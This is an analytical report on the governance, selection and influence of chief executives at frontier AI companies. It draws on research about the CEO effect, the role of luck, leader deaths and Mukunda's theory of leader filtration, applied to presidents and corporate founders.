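# Selecting and Vetting the People Who Lead Frontier AI Developers

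## Who leads frontier AI developers and how they got the job

A frontier AI developer is a company that trains AI models at or near the highest capability of the day. The best known are OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT; Anthropic, which makes Claude; and Google DeepMind, which makes Gemini. The group changes as models improve, so a company that trained a leading model three years ago and then stopped would no longer belong. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, passed in 2025, instead uses a fixed threshold, defining a frontier developer as anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations. A "large" frontier developer, which has heavier duties under the Act, also had revenue above $500 million in the previous year.

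Few companies develop frontier AI, so a small number of executives decide what the most capable systems learn to do, when the public gets them and how much money goes to safety. There is little research on these executives because the companies are few and most are young. Scholars have studied presidents, prime ministers and the heads of ordinary corporations for much longer, and the question throughout this report is how far their findings apply to these executives.

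### Chief executives, directors and owners

In most large companies, the law gives authority to a board of directors, which shareholders elect and which meets several times a year. The board appoints the chief executive, sets their pay and can dismiss them. It also approves the company's largest commitments. The chief executive runs the company day to day, hires the senior staff and makes most decisions under authority the board delegates. Some directors are also executives of the company. Independent directors neither work for the company nor have significant business ties to it, which is supposed to make it easier for them to question the chief executive.

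Founding a company does not in itself give a person legal power over it, though founders often keep large blocks of shares, and early employees may feel more loyal to them than to any board. A controlling shareholder, which can be a person or a group, has the legal power to decide who sits on the board and so, indirectly, who runs the company. A chief executive who is also the controlling shareholder therefore chooses the directors who are meant to supervise them.

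Nasdaq defines a "controlled company" as one in which a single person, group or company holds more than half the votes for directors, and it allows such a company to operate without a majority of independent directors. Anthropic told investors in its *Form S-1* (2026), the document a company files with the US securities regulator before selling shares to the public, that it is a controlled company, although a separate trust elects most of its directors. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, traced the founders' special share back to earlier examples at other technology companies.

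Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation. Directors of an ordinary company work mainly for its shareholders, but directors of a public benefit corporation must balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct, and a public purpose written into its charter. The purpose stated in Anthropic's filing is to develop and maintain advanced AI responsibly for the long-term benefit of humanity.

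Directors of a public benefit corporation have wide latitude in balancing profit with the company's public purpose. Delaware, where Anthropic is incorporated, protects them if their decision is informed and disinterested and a person of ordinary, sound judgment could approve it. Only shareholders can sue over the decision, and they must together own at least 2 percent of the stock or, in a listed company, $2 million worth if that is less. OpenAI's business became a public benefit corporation in October 2025. Companies can also give up benefit status, as xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, did in 2024 after starting as a benefit corporation in Nevada.

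### What these leaders settle personally

Boards meet rarely and delegate the rest of the work, so the chief executive or other managers make many of the choices that matter to outsiders. In an early example, OpenAI's management, under chief executive Sam Altman, decided to release ChatGPT as a free preview in November 2022. More than a million people signed up within five days. Helen Toner, a director at the time, said in 2024 that nobody had told the board in advance and that its members learned of the launch on Twitter. Altman replied that he strongly disagreed with her recollection of events.

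A developer's decision to refuse a customer can matter as much as a decision to release a product. In July 2025 the US Defense Department announced contracts worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. In February 2026 the department pressed Anthropic to drop its limits on military use. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused in a signed statement, keeping the company's bans on mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. The Trump administration then told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models and moved to label the company a supply-chain risk. Within days, OpenAI reached an agreement with the department and said its terms contained comparable limits. Amodei's signature is better evidence that he took responsibility for the refusal than that he made the decision himself, because it does not show how many colleagues or directors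 had agreed beforehand.

Chief executives also speak for their companies on how fast to develop AI. On September 12, 2026, Altman publicly backed Amodei's call to slow the development of advanced AI and proposed that independent evaluators work inside AI companies. A few days later, in Fortune's *Sam Altman on the burden of leading OpenAI amid AI safety concerns* (2026), he argued that safety, rather than business pressure, must determine how fast OpenAI moves. These statements are not binding. When Anthropic filed its share offering six weeks later, the commentator Mowshowitz (2026) concluded in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the company would admit the evaluators but would slow down only if the rest of the industry did too.

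Spending is harder to reverse. Hoffman, Gold and Goswami reported in *Founder control, Trump risk, giant losses* (2026) that Anthropic's filing disclosed $417 billion in future leases for computing and infrastructure. A chief executive normally needs the board's approval for commitments of that size, but usually decides which proposals the directors see and when.

### The people in the posts

The table lists eight developers, three of them Chinese. Their leaders can change quickly, so the last column gives the month for which each entry holds, and entries dated 2025 may be out of date.

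| Developer | Leader | Route to the post | Holds for |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Sam Altman, chief executive | Co-founded OpenAI in 2015; became chief executive in 2019 | December 2026 |
| Anthropic | Dario Amodei, chief executive | Left OpenAI and co-founded Anthropic in 2021 | October 2026 |
| Google DeepMind | Demis Hassabis, chief executive, under Google's chief executive Sundar Pichai | Co-founded DeepMind in 2010; Google bought it in 2014 and in 2023 put Hassabis in charge of its merged AI laboratories | December 2025 |
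| Meta | Mark Zuckerberg, chief executive and chairman | Co-founded the company, then Facebook, in 2004 | December 2025 |
| xAI | Elon Musk | Founded xAI in 2023; his rocket company SpaceX later bought it | September 2026 |
| DeepSeek | Liang Wenfeng, chief executive | Founded DeepSeek in 2023 with backing from High-Flyer, the hedge fund he had co-founded | December 2025 |
| Moonshot AI | Yang Zhilin, chief executive | Co-founded the company in 2023 | December 2025 |
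| Alibaba (Qwen models) | Eddie Wu, chief executive | One of Alibaba's co-founders; took over from Daniel Zhang in 2023 | December 2025 |

At OpenAI, two people now share the work of the top job. Altman is still chief executive, and Moore (2026), in *The rate of change has really been astonishing*, identified him by that title when he appeared on stage at an Amazon Web Services conference on December 1. But Greg Brockman, the company's president and another co-founder, now handles much of its daily management. Brockman dropped out of college in 2010 to join the payments company Stripe and became its chief technology officer, as he discussed in Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*. He left in 2015 to help start OpenAI.

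Greg Brockman's role at OpenAI grew as others left. Fidji Simo, Altman's deputy, went on medical leave in the spring of 2026 and stepped down in July, and Brockman took over the ChatGPT product business, according to PYMNTS's *Greg Brockman Takes Over OpenAI Product Business After Fidji Simo’s Departure* (2026). A reorganization then gave him nearly all of the commercial side as well. By late August he answered only to Altman, according to Parekh's newsletter post *AI* (2026), which draws on reporting by The Verge.

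The Information's *Brockman Pushes OpenAI Toward Cybersecurity—and a Showdown Over AI Safety* opens with an example of that authority. In August, Brockman called Denise Dresser, who had been chief revenue officer for eight months, and told her that her time at the company was ending. In public, he credited her with leading the revenue team "through a formative period" and presented the changes as a shift in what the company needed.

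Her successor, Dali Rajic, came from the cybersecurity company Wiz, so OpenAI does recruit outsiders for senior posts one level below the founders. In the same weeks, OpenAI lost its head of ethics and its head of safety systems, according to Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026), which does not attribute either exit to Brockman.

SpaceX now owns xAI, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic files for IPO*, but Musk was still supervising the company closely in September 2026. Fortune reported that he said he was living in a trailer at the time to oversee xAI's largest expansion yet.

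All eight leaders in the table helped found the company or laboratory they run. Six of them have kept the post or, like Altman at OpenAI, moved into it from the founding group. Brockman and the researcher Ilya Sutskever ran OpenAI's daily business through 2017, while Altman checked in about once a week. The New Yorker reported in April 2026 that the three made an informal agreement under which Altman would step down if the other two asked. Such an agreement serves some of the purposes of an appointment, but nobody outside the founding group compares the candidates or can enforce the terms.

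The other two cases involve a real appointment. Google's management chose Hassabis when it merged DeepMind with Google Brain, its other main AI laboratory, so a parent company picked the leader and its independent directors played at most a minor role. Alibaba's change came closest to ordinary corporate succession. In June 2023, months ahead of the change, the company announced that Wu would become chief executive and another co-founder, Joe Tsai, would become chairman. Both came from a circle that had known one another since 1999. Pichai, one level above Hassabis, is the table's only example of a hired manager who rose through the ranks. He joined Google in 2004 and became its chief executive in 2015, when the founders moved up to run its new parent company, Alphabet.

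None of these is a clear example of independent directors choosing from several candidates, some of them outsiders. That procedure is common in large listed companies, and much of the research on choosing chief executives assumes it. This is the first difficulty in applying that research to AI.

### Selection, vetting, monitoring and removal

Selecting a leader means comparing candidates for the top post, so its quality depends on both the candidates and the judgment of whoever chooses. A board that considers only one candidate is not selecting in any useful sense. At the AI companies, the closest thing to selection often happened when investors decided which founders to fund, and investors mainly consider whether a founder will build a valuable company.

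Vetting means checking a person for facts or traits that should rule them out, in the simplest case before appointment. Unlike selection, it doesn't require comparing candidates. A bank regulator, for example, can block a dishonest applicant without having a view on who would be best. Frontier AI developers face little outside vetting of their leaders.

US rules require a company listed on the stock market to report bankruptcies, criminal convictions and certain court orders involving its directors and top executives in the past ten years, as well as family ties among them. The rule on family ties is relevant to Anthropic, whose president and board chair, Daniela Amodei, is the chief executive's sister. Investors can read these disclosures and decline to buy shares, but the regulator does not judge whether a person is fit to lead.

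Monitoring leaders once they are in office provides better evidence than any interview, because it covers their conduct in the actual job. But leaders control much of what their monitors learn, which is the issue in Toner and Altman's dispute over ChatGPT. The choice of monitors also matters. When Anthropic added Chris Liddell, a former chief financial officer of Microsoft, to its board in February 2026, two of the five directors he joined were the company's chief executive and president.

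Removing a leader against his or her will takes legal power and enough support from staff and investors for the decision to hold. OpenAI's directors had the legal power when they dismissed Altman in November 2023, but not enough support, and he returned five days later.

A company that does one of these tasks badly depends more on the others. Directors can take a chance on an untested candidate if they can monitor that person closely and replace them easily. Founders who already hold the post were never selected, and usually never vetted, so only monitoring and removal remain unless an event such as a merger or a founder's departure reopens the question of who should lead. Mowshowitz expects Anthropic's founders to run the company indefinitely, with the trust taking over once enough of them have left. If he is right, Anthropic's second chief executive may be the first chosen from a field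 of candidates.

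## How much difference one leader makes

Choosing a leader carefully is worth the effort only if another person in the same post would have produced different results. Researchers can't observe the same company in the same years under two different leaders, so they estimate the difference indirectly. Some calculate how much of the variation in results across many organizations is associated with who was in charge. Others study cases in which an organization lost its leader to death, illness or a change of job.

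### The CEO effect

Studies of companies mostly use variance decomposition, which divides the spread in a set of results among possible causes. Researchers collect a yearly measure of success, such as return on assets (profit divided by the value of everything the company owns), for hundreds of companies over about 20 years. They calculate how much of the variation goes with the calendar year, which captures booms and recessions, then how much more goes with the industry, the company, and finally the individual chief executive. The additional variation from this last step is the CEO effect. Chief executives who consistently do worse than their circumstances predict add to it just as much as those who do better, so a large CEO effect means that leaders differ, even if they do poorly on average.

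The sociologists Stanley Lieberson and James O'Connor began this line of research in 1972 with a study of 13 industries over 20 years. Companies rarely used the title "chief executive" then, so they counted any new president or chairman as a change of leader, which must have introduced many errors. Other scholars commonly read their results as proof that leaders have little influence. Thomas (1988) argued that the study and its successors had consistently shown the opposite, and supported this with data on large British retailers.

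*Has the "CEO Effect" Increased in Recent Decades?* (Quigley and Hambrick, 2015) covers 1,015 US companies and 2,732 chief executives, going back to 1950. Quigley and Hambrick identified each company's top executive by hand from newspapers and filings. The table gives their results for return on sales, which is profit divided by revenue.

| Share of variance that goes with | 1950–1969 | 1970–1989 | 1990–2009 |
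|---|---|---|---|
| Calendar year | 3.1% | 1.7% | 1.8% |
| Industry | 38.7% | 10.2% | 3.7% |
| Company | 41.8% | 34.6% | 33.7% |
| Chief executive | 4.1% | 10.9% | 16.2% |
| Nothing in the model | 12.3% | 42.6% | 44.7% |

The CEO effect also rose for return on assets and for the ratio of a company's market value to its book value. Quigley and Hambrick suggest three reasons: investors began to demand bolder strategies, markets changed faster, and chief executives had more options, such as moving production abroad. But the unexplained share grew even more than the CEO effect, and luck is easier to mistake for leadership when results are more erratic.

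The estimates also depend on the order in which factors are added to the analysis. In *Reaffirming the CEO Effect Is Significant and Much Larger Than Chance*, Quigley and Graffin (2017) estimated that chief executives account for 18.0 percent of the variance in return on assets when added last and 52.8 percent when added first. Most of the gap is variance associated with both a company and the people who have run it, which the analysis attributes to whichever is added first.

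### How much of the effect is luck

Markus Fitza, a management scholar then at Texas A&M University, argued in 2014 that most of the CEO effect could be due to chance. He used results for the 1,500 largest US companies from 1993 to 2012, according to the trade publication Carrier Management (2015).

His point is easiest to see with invented data. Suppose that every company's result in every year is a random number, so skill makes no difference, and that each chief executive serves for five years. Some chief executives will still have better records than others, because five random numbers rarely average out to exactly the overall mean. The variance of an average of five independent numbers is one-fifth of the variance of a single number, so differences between chief executives would appear to explain about 20 percent of the variation. If the data cover 20 years, differences between company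 averages account for one-twentieth of the variation, or 5 percent. Taking out company effects first leaves about 15 percent that would be credited to the chief executives but is due to chance.

Quigley and Graffin's sample covered 3,627 chief executives over 20,348 company-years, or about 5.6 years each. By the same arithmetic, that should give 18 percent before company effects and 11 percent after. Quigley and Graffin got both figures when they replaced the real results with random numbers.

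Fitza had run the same kind of test. His random numbers produced an average CEO effect of 13.3 percent, against 17.7 percent in the real data. He subtracted 13.8 percent, the top of the range for random numbers, and concluded that only 3.9 to 5.0 percent of the variation could clearly be attributed to chief executives.

That subtraction takes away too much. Fitza's random data are all noise, so the labels pick up more by chance there than they would in real data. By Quigley and Graffin's figures, only a little over half of the variation in the real data is noise, so the labels should pick up about 6 points by chance, which reduces an effect of 18 percent to about 12. When Quigley and Graffin applied a standard statistical correction, they got 13.0 percent for the real data and zero for the random numbers. Their multilevel model, which treats chief executives as nested within companies and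 companies within industries, gave 21.8 percent for the real data and 0.1 percent for the random numbers.

These corrections work for luck that changes from year to year. Luck that lasts through a whole term is harder to remove. A new chief executive may benefit for years from a product that a predecessor developed, or inherit a scandal, as Mary Barra did with General Motors' recall of faulty ignition switches. Quigley and Graffin acknowledged the problem but thought that such events would cancel out, since luck can hide a leader's real influence as easily as imitate it. But the CEO effect measures the spread between leaders, and luck unconnected with skill increases that spread even though it cancels out in an average. Fitza (2017) replied in *How much do CEOs really matter?* that under more realistic assumptions about chance, the effect of leadership is almost indistinguishable from luck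 whichever method one uses.

*Leadership or luck?* (Berry and Fowler, 2021) describes a way to test whether leaders matter that allows for long runs of luck. The method keeps an organization's yearly results in their true order and shuffles the order of its leaders, without changing the length of each leader's term. A company whose leaders served for two, nine and five years might get the five-year leader first. If leaders matter, results should shift when the leadership really changed, so the true order should fit the results better than most of the shuffled ones. Trends and lucky streaks improve the fit of the true and shuffled orders equally. In a test on US cities, shuffled mayors, whose dates in office were random, "explained" 61 percent of the variation in employment growth.

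Berry and Fowler tested whether chief executives affected nine financial outcomes, using an average of 395 large US companies a year from 1970 onward. The true order of chief executives accounted for significantly more of the variation than shuffled orders for only one outcome, how much cash companies held. With nine independent tests, at least one would pass by luck more than a third of the time. For return on assets, the true order accounted for 13.6 percent of the variation and the shuffled orders for 14.7 percent.

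Berry and Fowler's test is sensitive enough for this result to count as evidence. In simulations, it almost always detected differences among leaders that made up 25 percent of the variation on their scale, which compares the spread among leaders with the spread of the noise. That equals about 10 percent of the variance, which is less than the CEO effects that Quigley and his colleagues reported for recent decades. But Berry and Fowler point out that boards may choose and motivate chief executives so well that those who get the job perform about equally. In that case, a randomly chosen replacement could still do much worse.

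Berry and Fowler also found that sports coaches make a clear difference, but that it takes years to tell which ones are good. The best first season of any coach in the National Football League was Adam Walsh's in 1945. When they simulated leagues in which every coach was equally good, at least one coach had a first season that impressive in 62 percent of the simulations. They could not distinguish any coach's record from luck until the fifth season. A board judging a chief executive on two good years has less evidence, because a coach plays a full schedule of games with clear winners each season.

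### Deaths, hospital stays and job changes

Leaders often lose their posts because results are bad, so comparing the years before and after a change of leader can mislead. Jones and Olken (2005), in *Do Leaders Matter?*, avoided this by studying national leaders who died in office of natural causes or in accidents, since the timing of these deaths is unrelated to the economy. They found 57 usable deaths between 1945 and 2000 and compared each country's average growth in the five years before the death with the five years after, excluding the year of the death.

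Growth fluctuates anyway, so they asked whether it changed more around a death than usual. Let σ be the size of the ordinary yearly fluctuations, and let θ be the growth that a leader one standard deviation better than average adds each year. The change between the two five-year averages then has a variance of

2σ²/5 + 2θ²(1 − ρ)

where ρ measures how alike successive leaders are. Jones and Olken found that the variance was 31 percent larger than the first term alone would produce. With σ at 6 percentage points and ρ at zero, θ is the square root of 0.31 × 36 / 5, or about 1.5 percentage points of growth a year. Over a decade that would make an economy about 16 percent larger. If successors tend to resemble the leaders they replace, θ must be larger still. For the same reason, replacing one leader with a close associate may change little even where leaders matter a great deal.

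Growth changed sharply after some of the deaths. China's economy grew by an average of 1.7 percent a year under Mao Zedong and 5.9 percent afterward. Mozambique's shrank by 7.7 percent a year under Samora Machel and grew by 2.4 percent a year after his death. But across all 57 deaths, the average change in growth was almost exactly zero, because gains in some countries roughly offset losses in others. Removing leaders at random would therefore achieve nothing on average, so any benefit depends on knowing which ones to remove.

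Jones and Olken found the effect mainly among autocrats, for whom θ was about 2.1 points, and detected none in democracies. Among autocracies, it was strongest in those without political parties or a legislature. Using a shuffling test, Berry and Fowler got nearly the same overall figure, 1.5 points, and also found little sign of an effect in democracies. But they note that the economists William Easterly and Steven Pennings, using a different method, found that leaders account for at least as much variation in democracies as in autocracies. Jones and Olken also had only a small sample of democratic leaders who died in office, so they could easily have missed a modest effect.

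A sudden death may disrupt a country whoever takes over, which would make leaders seem more influential than they are. Jones and Olken checked for this by dropping the first one or two years after the death, and the results generally held. The economists later compared successful and failed assassination attempts on national leaders, going back to 1875. Whether a bullet hits is largely a matter of chance, so the failed attempts serve as a control group. Successful assassinations of autocrats led to lasting moves toward democracy.

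Danish records allow similar tests on companies. In an early paper, *Do CEOs Matter?*, Bennedsen, Pérez-González and Wolfenzon (2010) found that company performance declined after a chief executive or a member of their close family died, but not after a board member died. The family deaths are informative because the chief executive stays in the job but has less attention to give it.

In the 2020 version of *Do CEOs Matter?*, the same researchers, Bennedsen and colleagues, studied 12,753 Danish companies from 1996 to 2012 and found that profitability and investment fell when the chief executive was hospitalized. Hospital stays by other senior executives had no similar effect. Because the same person runs the same company before and after, the results can't be explained by strong companies attracting strong leaders. But the study measures what a company loses when its leader is away, not what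 it would gain from a better one. The companies were also mostly small or medium-sized, according to the business school INSEAD's (2020) account of the research.

This difference helps reconcile the Danish results with Berry and Fowler's. A company can depend heavily on having a capable leader even if the candidates its board considers are hard to tell apart by their results.

Bertrand and Schoar (2003), in *Managing with Style*, came closer to comparing leaders directly by tracking top managers who moved from one company to another. If both companies borrowed heavily under the same manager, the manager was probably the reason. They found such patterns in investment, finance and organization, and linked them to differences in company performance. This result would matter for AI companies because it concerns what leaders decide as well as how much money their companies make.

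The study has not held up well. Jarosiewicz and Ross (2023), in *Revisiting managerial “style”*, tried to repeat it and got weaker effects. When they assigned managers to random periods at their companies instead of their actual tenures, the results were generally just as strong. Managers who move are also unusual. Quigley and Hambrick cite research in which only 5 to 7 percent of chief executives had led more than one company in the sample, and the companies that gave them their second chief executive job were looking for someone who had already made a mark.

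### The argument that leaders have little room

In *The Ambiguity of Leadership* (1977), the organizational theorist Jeffrey Pfeffer made the case that leaders affect results less than people believe. Organizations choose their leaders from a narrow pool, he argued, so the people who reach the top tend to think and act alike. They control few of the things that determine results, because colleagues, rules and earlier commitments limit them and because many causes, such as demand for the product, lie outside the organization. In his view, people credit leaders anyway, partly because it is comforting to believe that someone is in control.

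In 1985 James Meindl and two co-authors built on this work, calling the habit the "romance of leadership" and finding that it is strongest when results are extremely good or extremely bad. Pfeffer and Gerald Salancik had already found that mayors have limited influence over city budgets. Similarly, Berry and Fowler found no effect of US mayors on employment, crime or the size of the city workforce. State governors did affect revenue and property crime, but not income or employment. Leaders seem to influence what they directly control more than the broad outcomes that voters care about.

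Pfeffer's argument that constraints limit what leaders can do was strongest when he made it. In Quigley and Hambrick's data, industry and company together accounted for about 80 percent of the variance in return on sales between 1950 and 1969. Their share fell to about 37 percent between 1990 and 2009, although luck may explain much of the variance they no longer account for. His argument that leaders come from a narrow pool applies only where some process narrows the pool. Large listed companies and established democracies have such a process, and researchers have had the most trouble detecting differences between leaders there.

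### Whether AI developers fit the conditions

Most researchers agree that leaders matter more in some settings than in others. They call the freedom of action that a setting allows "managerial discretion". Lieberson and O'Connor found larger effects in fast-growing industries than in slow-growing ones, and Quigley and Hambrick cite a later finding that the CEO effect is much larger in the United States than in Japan, where culture gives executives less leeway. In the Danish hospital study, the effects were larger in growing companies, in family-controlled ones and in industries that depend on skilled staff. Schoar, Yeung and Zuo (2020), in *The Effect of Managers on Systematic Risk*, found that managers had more influence on a company's exposure to market-wide risk when the company was smaller or lacked an independent board. Like Bertrand and Schoar, they relied on managers who change companies,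 so their result needs the same caution.

In *Managerial Style and Attention*, Dessein and Santos offer a theory of why complexity should also affect how much difference a leader makes. Managers cannot attend to everything, and in a complex environment they concentrate on what they already understand. A small difference in expertise can then grow into a large difference in what the company does. A chief executive who came up through research might run the same AI company very differently from one who came up through sales.

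AI developers fit several of these conditions. The industry is young and growing quickly, it depends on a small number of highly skilled researchers, and its leaders make decisions with little precedent. The constraints on those leaders vary more between companies. Zuckerberg's position is closer than Altman's to that of an autocrat without a legislature, since OpenAI's directors were at least able to dismiss Altman once. Hassabis, unlike either of them, answers to a superior.

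Other features suggest that one leader makes less difference. The leading developers are no longer small, and spending commitments made today will limit later leaders. Anthropic's computing leases, for example, would bind any successor to Dario Amodei. Three of the eight developers described earlier are Chinese, and the contrast between the United States and Japan suggests that findings about American executives may not apply to them.

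Nobody can yet directly measure how much difference a leader makes at these companies. Decomposition only works on companies that have had at least two leaders, so Quigley and Graffin dropped those with only one. Amodei has led Anthropic since its founding, so no statistical method can separate his influence from the company's. OpenAI's one change of chief executive, in 2019, is far too little to separate the effect of leadership from everything else that happened in AI at the time.

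Researchers have also mostly measured profits and economic growth, averaged over thousands of ordinary years, while the concern about AI developers is more often a few unusual decisions, such as whether to release a system that may be dangerous. A leader with almost no measurable effect on average profits could still make such a decision alone. Pfeffer's argument about narrow selection also applies poorly to these founders, because almost no one screened them for the jobs they now hold. They may therefore differ from one another more than the chief executives in the studies do, though nobody has measured this.

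Competition is the best reason to doubt that the choice of leader changes much beyond the company. Anthropic refused the Defense Department's terms at considerable cost, but the department still got a supplier in OpenAI. It is hard to know whether OpenAI would have obtained the limits it described if Anthropic had not refused first.

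## Insiders, outsiders and founders: how the route to the top affects results

Pfeffer thought leaders mattered little, partly because organizations choose them from a narrow pool of similar people. Gautam Mukunda, a political scientist who later taught at Harvard Business School, studied what happens when someone reaches the top without the screening that narrows the pool. He addressed this question in his doctoral thesis and two books, *Indispensable* (2012) and *Picking Presidents* (2022). Management researchers have studied similar questions about founders and about chief executives hired from outside a company.

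### Leader filtration

In his 2011 thesis, *The paths of glory*, Mukunda explains a leader's influence in two stages. First, an institution watches its possible leaders for years and drops those who don't fit. The remaining candidates end up so alike that it hardly matters which one wins. Mukunda calls this process leader filtration and the people who come through it filtered leaders. Some people get around it, for example by inheriting a company or by becoming president when the president dies. Such an unfiltered leader may be very different from anyone else who could have had the job. Second, the leader takes office and runs into limits, such as colleagues, rivals and laws. An unfiltered leader has a large effect only where those limits are weak.

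Mukunda told Koch (2012), in *The making of a stellar president*, that candidates also adapt to whatever the institution rewards. The process therefore makes candidates more alike, and it removes the unusually good along with the unusually bad. As a result, Mukunda expects most filtered leaders to be competent, and unfiltered leaders to be great or terrible more often. *Picking Presidents* uses Apple as an example, saying that Steve Jobs did things no other chief executive would have imagined, while his successor, Tim Cook, is a typical filtered leader.

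Some filters are tighter than others. Mukunda's examples of tight filters include the military, the government of Singapore and General Electric, according to *Does experience really count for leaders?* (Whitford and Elkind, 2012), a review of his book *Indispensable*. He considers American presidential elections and venture capitalists' vetting of entrepreneurs to be loose filters. Mukunda told NPR that 19 of the 40 presidents he studied were unfiltered, compared with at most three British prime ministers since 1832, as the local radio station KASU reported.

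To judge whether a leader mattered, Mukunda asks what the person likely to have led instead would have done. Thomas Jefferson, a filtered president, bought the Louisiana territory from France in 1803, but John Adams or James Madison would probably have been president otherwise, and both supported the purchase (Fortune, 2013). Abraham Lincoln, who was unfiltered, is the opposite case. Mukunda argues that if Lincoln's rival William Seward had been president in 1861, the government might have given up Fort Sumter, where the Civil War began, and there might have been no war.

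Mukunda's arguments here depend on guesses about what people who never faced the decision would have done. Whitford and Elkind questioned his view that Jefferson's part in the Louisiana Purchase was "minimal". The thesis also covers eight famously influential leaders from business, science, the military and dictatorships, all of whom count as unfiltered. This is weak support because selecting influential leaders leaves out unfiltered ones who changed nothing.

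### The test on American presidents

In *Enter the Presidents*, a chapter of *Indispensable*, Mukunda predicted that unfiltered leaders would tend to have a high impact and that their performance would vary more. To test this, he combined historians' ratings into a "consensus ranking" of presidents. He used eight years of national political experience before taking office as the dividing line between filtered and unfiltered presidents, with some adjustments for how they reached office.

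Seven of the top ten presidents were unfiltered: Lincoln, Franklin Roosevelt, Washington, Theodore Roosevelt, Wilson, Eisenhower and Polk. So were eight of the bottom ten: Harding, Pierce, Andrew Johnson, George W. Bush, Grant, Fillmore, Tyler and Coolidge. Only four of the 20 in the middle were unfiltered. If the labels had nothing to do with the ranking, a split at least this lopsided would happen about once in 1,600 times.

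The odds depend on labeling a few presidents correctly. Andrew Johnson had spent 17 years in Congress, according to The Wilson Quarterly. Mukunda counts him as unfiltered anyway, because Lincoln chose him as running mate to win over Democrats who supported the war, and Johnson became president when Lincoln was assassinated. Harry Truman also took over when a president died, but Mukunda counts him as filtered, because Democratic leaders picked him knowing that Roosevelt would not live out his term. The distinction is reasonable, but Mukunda drew it knowing how both presidencies turned out. Polk is also hard to label, since he had been speaker of the House and a nationally known governor, according to the White House Historical Association's *A "Dark Horse" in Sunlight and Shadow*.

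If Johnson and Polk count as filtered, the odds of a split that lopsided rise to about one in 210. Washington, Grant and Eisenhower are harder to classify. They were generals, and Mukunda treats the military as one of the tightest filters, but it screened them for a different job. If they count as filtered too, the odds rise to about one in 21. The pattern therefore holds up under small corrections but becomes weak if military careers count as screening for the presidency.

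Historians also change their minds about presidents. C-SPAN, an American public affairs television network, has polled them repeatedly, and Public Seminar (2026) called its survey one of the most widely cited efforts to evaluate presidents. George W. Bush had left the bottom ten by 2017, according to Brewminate (2025). Grant climbed from 33rd in 2000 to 20th in 2021, while Wilson fell from 6th to 13th. All three, who are among the 15 unfiltered presidents at the extremes of Mukunda's ranking, have moved toward the middle.

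Rankings also reflect the times in which presidents served. Good Authority, a political science website, argued that people want to know the "value added" of having one person in office instead of another, and that rankings do not isolate it. The psychologist Dean Simonton found in 1986 that historians' ratings were correlated with factors such as how long a president served and how many of those years the country was at war. Mukunda told Koch that hard times probably make unfiltered leaders slightly more likely. If crises make both unfiltered presidents and extreme reputations more likely, the two would be correlated even if a president's background made no difference.

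James Buchanan, whom most historians rank as the worst president, was a filtered leader. He was the second most experienced person ever to win the office, and he did little as the Civil War approached. Mukunda argues that Southern leaders controlled the Democratic nomination in the 1850s and accepted only candidates who favored slavery, so the process was "selecting for failure". This is plausible, but the theory could explain any filtered leader's failure in the same way. It also means that how well a filter works depends on the qualities it rewards.

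Other studies have tested whether experience makes presidents better on average. Balz (2010), in *Ready to Lead on Day One*, compared presidents' careers with seven expert surveys and found no sign that political experience helps and weak evidence that time as a mayor or in Congress hurts. Sides (2011) described research by Joseph Uscinski and Arthur Simon, who linked military service and governing a large state to higher ratings and found that Washington outsiders do poorly. Balz's result fits Mukunda's theory, which is more about the spread of results than the average. Uscinski and Simon's result suggests that outsiders may also do worse on average.

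### Chief executives from outside

Companies provide far more cases than the presidency does, and their profits are easier to measure than a president's greatness. For decades, researchers asked whether outsiders do better or worse than insiders as chief executives. Struggling companies hire more outsiders, and after adjusting for this, most researchers found little difference on average.

A study of 193 chief executives by Anthea Zhang and Nandini Rajagopalan found little difference between insiders and outsiders in the first few years, but insiders did better later, PropertyCasualty360 reported in 2010. Outsiders did better at companies with a recent history of poor results, according to MIT Sloan Management Review's *When Is an Outsider CEO a Good Choice?*, which covers 90 airline and chemical companies over 30 years. A 2017 analysis by Donald Schepker and four co-authors, covering more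 than 13,000 successions in 60 samples, found that outsiders made more strategic changes and that their companies tended to do worse in the long run.

In *CEO selection as risk-taking*, Quigley, Hambrick and colleagues (2019) asked instead whether results vary more under outsiders. They studied 1,027 changes of chief executive at listed US companies between 2006 and 2011, and classed 445 of the new chief executives as outsiders because they had joined the company no more than two years before taking over. They measured each company's return on assets relative to its industry, and subtracted the average for the two years before the change from the average for the new leader's first four full years. A company that went from three percentage points below its industry to two above it would score +5.

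The table shows the standard deviation of these scores (how far they typically are from the average) and the share of leaders whose companies improved or declined by more than six points.

| Comparison | Standard deviation, insiders | Standard deviation, outsiders | Beyond six points, insiders | Beyond six points, outsiders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 1,027 successions | 7.08 | 9.24 | 27.2% | 39.8% |
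| 133 pairs in the same industry and year with similar earlier profits | 5.00 | 6.18 | 21.1% | 25.6% |
| 326 pairs of companies about equally likely to hire an outsider | 8.03 | 9.10 | 27.6% | 35.6% |

Outsiders' results spread about 31 percent wider than insiders' in the full sample, but only 24 and 13 percent wider in the matched pairs. Part of the raw difference therefore comes from the kind of company that hires an outsider. A further test, meant to allow for differences that nobody can observe, such as a board's appetite for risk, also showed a wider spread for outsiders, but the result only just reached the usual threshold for statistical significance.

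Quigley and colleagues give two main reasons for the wider spread in outsiders' results. Outsiders know less about the company, and the board knows less about them, so it is more likely to overrate or underrate them. Outsiders also tend to make bigger changes, which magnifies the effects of both good and bad judgment. In an earlier and much smaller study, Elizabeth Bailey and Constance Helfat found that results were more extreme for outsiders from a different industry than for those from the same industry. That fits the first reason, because a board finds it harder to judge a record from an unfamiliar business.

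The corporate evidence is sounder than the presidential evidence, but it tests a milder version of the idea. Someone with three years at a company counts as an insider in this study, which is far short of the long screening Mukunda describes. Most of the outsiders had probably been tightly filtered at another company. The gap between thoroughly filtered and completely unfiltered leaders could therefore be wider than these figures suggest.

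### Founders as chief executives

Founders do not go through a company's selection process. A 2009 study by the finance scholar Rüdiger Fahlenbrach reported that founders ran about 11 percent of the largest US listed companies, and that these companies spent more on research and equipment than others. An investor who put equal amounts into each of them from 1993 to 2002 would have beaten a comparable benchmark by 8.3 percent a year, or by 4.4 percent after adjusting for differences in industry, company and chief executive.

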